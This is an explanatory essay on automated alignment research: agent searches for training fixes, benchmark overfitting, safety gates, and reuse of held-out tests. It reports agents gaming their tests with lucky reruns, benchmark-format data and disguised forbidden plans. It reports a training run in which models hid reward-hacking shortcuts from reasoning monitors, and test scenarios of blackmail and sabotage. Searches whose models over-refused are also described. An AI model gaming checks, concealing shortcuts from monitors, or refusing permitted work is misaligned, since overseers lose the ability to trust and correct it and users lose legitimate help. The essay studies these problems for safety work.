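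They repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team scored on a different benchmark. The agents trained models with 453 methods, and every team improved on its own benchmark. But on the benchmarks a team hadn't optimized for, the model trained with its winning method did about as well on average as the untrained model, which suggests the agents had mostly learned to raise their benchmark scores rather than make the model less vulnerable to jailbreaks.

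Similarly, when Anthropic trained a model on ethical dilemmas much like those in one of its own tests, misaligned behavior fell on that test but not in separate automated audits. This can be worse than no improvement, because the test becomes less useful for detecting a problem that remains. Other training did generalize, such as training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave) and on stories about AIs behaving admirably.

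Using several benchmarks makes this kind of overfitting harder, but someone has to build them and check that they measure different things. Much of the human judgment in Chen and colleagues' study went into choosing the tests. They read roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark before accepting it, and rejected benchmarks that were too similar to ones they already had.

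### The comparison with 28 researchers

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the 28 researchers worked on. According to Chen and colleagues, the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. The average was 8.6 hours on the four faults where at least one human idea had passed the gate and scored above zero.

Anthropic reports that the agents' best method closed 85% of the gap on deception, averaged over several runs, while the ideas from six researchers closed 20% on average. This compares the best of more than 150 attempts by the agents with the average of a few by the researchers. Anthropic also says the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal, which is a fairer comparison.

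Unlike the humans, the agents could also learn from each trial. At their usual pace, they would have tried at least 20 methods in 6.4 hours. Some of the winner's lead will have been luck, because it had the highest of about 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They take it as support for a division of labor in which people choose the tests, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

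### What gets past a gate

On the gate's tests, knowledge scores stayed level or rose for eight of the ten winning methods, and mathematics scores did so for seven. However, the method targeting reward hacking lost 10 points in mathematics. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten methods, but the drops were too small to detect reliably with the gate's 200 prompts.

The gate rejects a method only if the 95% confidence intervals for the trained and untrained models' scores don't overlap. Under that rule, detecting a 3-point drop would take about 3,600 prompts. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt should take fewer, because both answer the same questions.

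Any one of the ten measured drops could be chance, but if the methods had no effect on instruction-following, all ten scores would fall only about one time in a thousand. Although the true figure is somewhat higher because several faults share an untrained model, the damage is very probably real. A developer who looked only at the gate's verdicts would have missed it.

Two further searches by Chen and colleagues had a gate that could detect much smaller changes. Twelve agents spent a week on each of two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behavior at once. This time the score came from the Petri audit. A model can easily do well in such an audit by refusing almost everything, so one gate rejected models that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the untrained model did. Other gates checked for incoherent answers, signs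 that the model knew it was being tested, and significantly worse results on any of the ten behaviors.

On the 32-billion-parameter model, 69 of the 73 rejected submissions refused too much. The highest-scoring of these had a safety score of 48.0, compared with 21.6 for the best submission that passed. Without this gate, the search would have kept that model despite its excessive refusals. By contrast, reducing one of the ten harmful behaviors hardly conflicted with reducing the others, and 116 of the 340 scored submissions reduced all ten.

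Both winners barely passed the refusal gate, although the increase in unjustified refusal was tiny. On a scale from 1 (no unjustified refusal) to 10, the average rating rose from 1.011 to 1.047 on the smaller model and from 1.002 to 1.015 on the larger. When a search can raise its score by doing some damage, its winner will tend to do about as much damage as the gate allows. Developers should therefore choose a tolerance they would accept in the final model.

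### Gates over several rounds

Small losses can add up if a loop repeatedly trains its own latest model. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by comparing every new version's helpfulness with the original model's. If a test allowed a loss of 2 points relative to the previous version, a model could lose 20 points over ten rounds and still pass every time. Applying the same allowance relative to the original limits the total measured loss to 2 points.

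In each round, their system attacks the current model with several automated methods and collects the attacks that succeed. An agent running on GPT-4o then helps find a training recipe that makes the model resist them. A recipe's score is how much it reduces successful attacks, and the gate checks whether the model follows instructions and is willing to answer harmless requests. For each of the four models they tested, the search stopped after one to three successful rounds, when no new candidate passed the gate.

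Zheng and colleagues held out two kinds of attack, including X-Teaming, in which several AI agents adapt their approach over a long conversation. The average success rate of these attacks across the four models fell from 86% to 31%. Among the leading commercial and open models they tested, GPT-5.6-Luna had the lowest rate, at 57%.

Instruction-following still fell by 1.3 to 2.1 points on all four models. Ministral also lost about 5 points on a difficult science test that the gate didn't cover, though the other three models' scores on it rose or stayed the same. These are single runs, so some of the changes could be chance. But the study was independent of Chen's and had the same pattern of large gains on the measured fault, some transfer to unfamiliar tests, and small losses in instruction-following within the gate's tolerance.

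### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

In most of Chen's experiments, a strong model corrects a much weaker one. Developers may eventually want a current model to align its more capable successor. As an early trial, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 to align. This version had received some initial training with alignment-related data, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. It was only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, scoring 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index compared with Sonnet 5's 156.

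Sonnet had to correct all ten faults together, and a Petri audit provided the score. The gates rejected solutions that made any fault significantly worse, increased refusals of harmless requests or made the model more aware of being tested. To keep trials fast, the rules let Sonnet create training data but not change the training method.

In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 solutions. The best one closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That solution used about 2,400 examples made from simple templates and public datasets. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure.

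The 65% figure needs some caution because Sonnet was optimizing for the audit itself, so Petri was no longer a held-out test as it had been for the small models. The figure was also the best of more than 50 results. Anthropic's usual training has to prepare a model for far more than these ten faults, so the two procedures had different goals. Chen and colleagues say in the earlier version of their paper that the result doesn't directly apply to overall alignment.

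On the other hand, the ban on new training methods may have held Sonnet back. When Chen and colleagues limited the agents to ordinary supervised training in a test on sycophancy, the best method closed only 4.5% of the gap, even though the agents could build any data the usual rules allowed. Without the limit, they reached 26.4%. Adding one technique, in which the model learns to stay close to a frozen copy of itself, raised the result from 4.5% to 18.7%. These were single runs on one small model, but they suggest that better data can't always replace a better method.

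### Three ways the approach could fail

Chen and colleagues expect trouble first with faults that nobody can measure. Some may first appear in the most capable models, and others may have seemed too minor in earlier models for anyone to build a benchmark. In the second version of the paper, they dropped "reliably" from the title and added "well-characterized", which fits the faults they studied.

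*Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns of research errors that nobody notices. Chen and colleagues reply that their own task is comparatively safe because they test whether a fix works with an objective benchmark rather than relying on a person who might be fooled. This is a reasonable answer for the ten faults. But people still choose the benchmarks, and the agents have nothing to optimize when a fault has no benchmark.

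A good test can also miss rare behavior. The searches on the two larger models audited each submission over 548 conversations. If a model did something catastrophic in one in 10,000 conversations, an audit of that size would miss it about 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest better ways of estimating very small risks and software that turns a few examples of a newly discovered fault into a realistic test.

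Feedback on harder faults may also be slow. Chen's agents could try more than a hundred methods per fault because each method took half an hour to train. Some faults may appear only when a model has worked on its own for days. If one trial took two days, five agents with one GPU each would complete five trials in 48 hours. Work on capabilities often gets faster feedback, so alignment could keep improving and still fall behind.

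The third danger is that the automated researcher games its tests. The monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for attempted cheating. In 26 of these, the agent retrained the same model in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, it made training data that copied the format of a benchmark, and in eight it disguised a forbidden plan. Some attempts fell into more than one category. Only one flagged method, a lucky rerun, reached the top three methods for its fault, and none became a reported winner.

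This rate is low compared with those of other research agents that had easy ways to cheat. That is probably due in part to the setup, which hid the test questions and checked the code before each run. The figure also includes only the cheating that the monitor found. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor found most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its written reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

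Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that tried harder to raise its score could tamper with the evaluation, overfit the held-out data or report only its best runs. Chen and colleagues propose training automated researchers to be easier to monitor, and using them to search for better monitoring methods. Under the second proposal, agents would improve the checks on agents like themselves, so people would need an independent way to test whether the new checks work.

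## Whether an alignment test survives repeated selection

An alignment test that catches nine in ten faulty recipes cuts the danger to a tenth only if the fault has no effect on the score that the search optimizes.

Suppose a search produces 1,000 recipes, of which 50 have a hidden fault. The test catches 45 of the 50 and passes all 950 sound recipes. Five of the 955 recipes that pass are faulty, or about 0.5%. If the fault doesn't affect the score, the top-scoring recipe that passes is no more likely to be faulty than any other, so the loop adopts a faulty recipe about once in 190 searches.

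Now suppose the fault raises the score by two standard deviations, as it might if it made the model better at exploiting its grader. If scores are normally distributed, the best of the 950 sound recipes is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the sound average. The best of the five faulty recipes is on average 1.2 above the faulty average, which is 2 above the sound average, so it also scores about 3.2 above the sound average. A faulty recipe has the highest score 46% of the time.

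| Effect of the fault on the score | Winner faulty, no test | Winner faulty, with the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.5% |
| Raises it by 1 standard deviation | 51% | 8% |
| Raises it by 2 standard deviations | 96% | 46% |

Faulty recipes are rare among the survivors but common among the very highest scores. If a survivor's score is x standard deviations above the sound average, and the fault is worth two, then

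odds of being faulty = (5 / 950) · e^(2x − 2)

A recipe that scores 1 and passes the alignment test has a 0.5% chance of being faulty. The chance rises to 22% at a score of 3 and 68% at a score of 4. A bigger search produces a higher-scoring winner, so the same test gives less protection against selecting a faulty recipe. With 10,000 recipes in the same proportions, the winner is faulty about 77% of the time. If the extra points come from real ability rather than error in the score, measuring the winner's score again won't reveal whether it is faulty.

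A loop also selects among recipes many times. Over ten rounds, each with new recipes and new faults, a fault that doesn't affect the score ends up in a selected recipe at least once about 5% of the time. A fault that raises the score by two standard deviations does so almost every time. Selection can also help developers, since a recipe with a fault that lowers its score will hardly ever be selected.

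These figures are based on a fixed 90% catch rate, but an automated researcher often edits a rejected recipe and submits it again. If the fault survives the edits and each version has an independent 10% chance of passing, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten versions passes. An edit may also remove the fault, as the developers hope. The outcome depends largely on whether the fault is easier to fix or to hide.

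### How reuse wears out a held-out test

A test can also become unreliable with repeated use when nobody is trying to game it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that a score on held-out data is a valid estimate only if the model doesn't depend on that data. If a researcher tests a fixed list of 100 models and reports the best score, standard corrections can remove the bias. Those corrections no longer work once she uses earlier scores to choose each new model, as people do when they tune settings or compete on a leaderboard.

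Suppose a contestant who knows nothing about the subject takes a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. She fills in 100 answer sheets by tossing coins and learns the score of each, which is always close to 50%. She then reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below half and makes a final sheet by majority vote among all 100. It will score about 60%. With 1,000 sheets she could reach about 79%, without having learned anything that would help with new questions. Each score reveals a little about the right answers, and the vote combines that information. A research loop that keeps small gains on one test does something similar, though less efficiently.

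Dwork and colleagues limit the damage by counting bits of feedback. Let β be the chance that a test, because of the particular questions in it, misjudges a recipe that somebody chose in advance. After k yes-or-no answers, a researcher could have seen any of 2^k histories, and each could lead her to a different recipe. So

chance that the test misjudges the chosen recipe ≤ 2^k · β

If β is one in a billion, 20 answers raise this limit to about one in a thousand, and 30 answers remove the guarantee. This is the worst case, and most searches would weaken the guarantee more slowly.

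### Limited feedback, fresh tests and audits

Developers can make a test last longer by revealing less about its results. Dwork and colleagues' algorithm Thresholdout compares a model's results on the training data with its results on the held-out data. If the two are close, the researcher learns only that they are close. If they differ, she gets the held-out result with random noise added. The number of checks the held-out data can support grows exponentially with the size of that data, as long as the number of times she overfits stays within a limit that grows with the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out this limit and proposes a separate set of data for confirming hypotheses before publication.

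Another of their algorithms, SparseValidate, answers almost any yes-or-no question and relies on most of the answers being predictable. If at most five of 1,000 checks fail, only about 8 trillion sequences of results are possible. Recording one takes 43 bits rather than 1,000, so the researcher learns far less about the test than from 1,000 unpredictable results. Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015) applies a related idea to competitions, where the leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin.

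Agents learn very little from an alignment gate that returns only pass or fail. Those in the study by Chen and colleagues learned more because they received a result for every benchmark they were trying to improve. This is one reason the separate Petri audits mattered.

An audit that plays no part in selection loses none of its reliability, and it can still inform a few decisions. By the formula, one final choice between releasing a model and withholding it adds one bit, which at most doubles the chance of a misjudgment. Five cycles of auditing and revising could multiply that chance by 32, even if the audit returned only pass or fail.

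The guarantees depend on the held-out questions being a fair sample of the questions that matter. If a test misses five faulty recipes because it never puts the model under pressure, a fresh set of questions without pressure will miss the same five. Developers then need a different kind of test, and they may not know it. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what its written reasoning shows. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the benchmark that measures the ability didn't exist yet.

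### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Training can directly make a test unreliable. Developers often read a model's written reasoning to check whether it took an improper shortcut. In October 2026, Google disclosed that in one training run it had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run as small and not part of any production model.

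Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably risen by about a quarter. If the signs in the solutions reflect the true number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

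In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the drop. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

A research loop could get the same result without such a penalty if it ranks recipes partly by how seldom a monitor finds shortcuts in the trained models' reasoning. A recipe that makes models mention their shortcuts less often would then score as well as one that makes them take fewer. Developers can avoid this by leaving the monitor out of the score, but then they can't select for what it measures.

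### Training on the cases and training on the reasons

Anthropic's work on blackmail shows how two recipes can look equally good on one test and differ elsewhere. The test gives a model a strong goal and places it in fictional dilemmas where it could achieve that goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the AI behaved well.

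This lowered the rate of misbehavior from 22% to only 15%. Training on responses that also reasoned about the ethics of the choice lowered it to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%, though separate audits showed no such gain.

A model trained on 3 million tokens of another dataset did as well on the dilemmas as one trained on 85 million tokens of the test-like data. In this other dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The model trained on the advice data also had the best overall result for misaligned behavior on a broader automated assessment. A search that ranked recipes by the dilemmas alone would have scored the two equally. With limited compute, it might have selected the advice data because it needed less training, without measuring the broader improvement in behavior.

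Released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in the test and almost never blackmailed anyone there. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those dilemmas. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison isolates the effect of that training less well than the experiments do.

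Giving reasons seems to help only if the reasons are good. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, the misbehavior rate was 19% instead of about 1%. In another experiment, fictional stories and documents about the constitution cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, although none were written to resemble the test.

The benefit of the documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning. This is encouraging, because further training can undo a fix. But the environments in that later stage were meant to make models harmless, and months of reinforcement learning on coding or mathematics would be a harder test.

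In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values if they were previously trained on different documents about how the model should behave. So an automated researcher that copies a successful fine-tuning stage into a new recipe may not get the same values.

Seven months after Kutasov's results, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies what happens inside models, finds that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov's finding that some training carries over and some doesn't, but it suggests that training that carries over is still hard to produce reliably, even for a company that has studied the problem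 closely. Until that changes, developers should assume that a pass on one test applies mainly to situations like those in the test.

### When human judgment is the test

Some questions have no benchmark, so people have to judge the work themselves. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute describe "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about a far more capable one. Nobody can safely check the answer by giving the capable model the chance to do serious harm and seeing whether it does.

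Bowkis and colleagues argue that optimization makes the flaws in human judgment matter more. Training on human feedback favors work that reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

Suppose agents make 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 99% of the obvious errors but only half of the subtle ones. Reviewers catch 94% overall, and about one obvious error and five subtle ones get through. If training reinforces the approved work, and the agents' later errors have the same mix as those that got through, reviewers will catch only about 57% of the later errors. The agents may make fewer errors by then, but a safety assessment that still used the 94% figure would greatly overstate the share that reviewers catch.

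Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file scheming_test.py, which reveals to the model that it is being tested. They expect agents to eventually propose their own alignment metrics, and a hidden flaw in such a metric would spread to all the research that optimizes for it.

Human scientists have made many bad judgments too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that an aether carried light, and gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments and Einstein's special relativity. The mistake did little lasting harm because later work corrected it. With alignment, the correction might come only after developers had released a dangerous model. This is a good argument against relying on reviewers' approval alone, though it is weaker for faults that a benchmark can measure.

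### Tests with different weaknesses

A faulty recipe is much less likely to pass several tests if each test has different weaknesses. In the example with 1,000 recipes, suppose the developers add a second test that also catches 90% of the faulty ones and misses them independently of the first. Only one faulty recipe in 100 passes both tests, so on average 0.5 of the 50 faulty recipes survive. If the fault is worth two standard deviations, the winner is then faulty about 6% of the time instead of 46%. A third such test reduces that to below 1%.

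The added test helps much less if it misses many of the same faulty recipes as the original. If it misses half of the faulty recipes that the original one missed, the winner is still faulty about a quarter of the time. If it misses all of them, it makes the developers more confident in the winner without making the winner any less likely to be faulty.

Bowkis and colleagues make this point about evidence in general. They imagine ten papers that each support the conclusion that a new model isn't scheming, meaning secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If the odds of scheming start at even and each paper halves them, ten independent papers reduce the chance to about 0.1%. But the papers might all rely on the same theory of how models behave. If there is a 10% chance that this theory is wrong and the papers are worthless, the chance of scheming is about 5%, roughly 50 times higher, even though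 no single paper contains a mistake.

Using benchmarks from different sources helps, as it did in Chen's study, but they all measure a model's behavior in a test, so a model that recognizes tests could pass every one. Monitoring the model's internal activations should fail for different reasons. Lindsey lists such monitoring among the team's current priorities because models increasingly reason without writing it down.

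Test weaknesses that are independent across ordinary recipes may become correlated during a search. An agent that receives the result of every test can keep editing until a recipe passes them all, and some of the recipes that pass will be among the few whose flaws every test misses. Developers therefore get more from a varied set of tests if they withhold some from the agents.

Developers could plant faults to measure how often two tests miss the same ones. Bowkis and colleagues propose a version of this for research, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team uses agents to help find them. For recipes, a developer might train 500 models with known faults. Suppose a behavioral audit and a monitor of internal activations each catch 90% of them, so that each misses about 50. If the monitor misses about five of the 50 that the audit missed, the two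 tests are close to independent, whereas 25 would mean that they tend to miss the same faults. The result would apply only to faults that somebody thought of planting, and the overlap could be greater for others.
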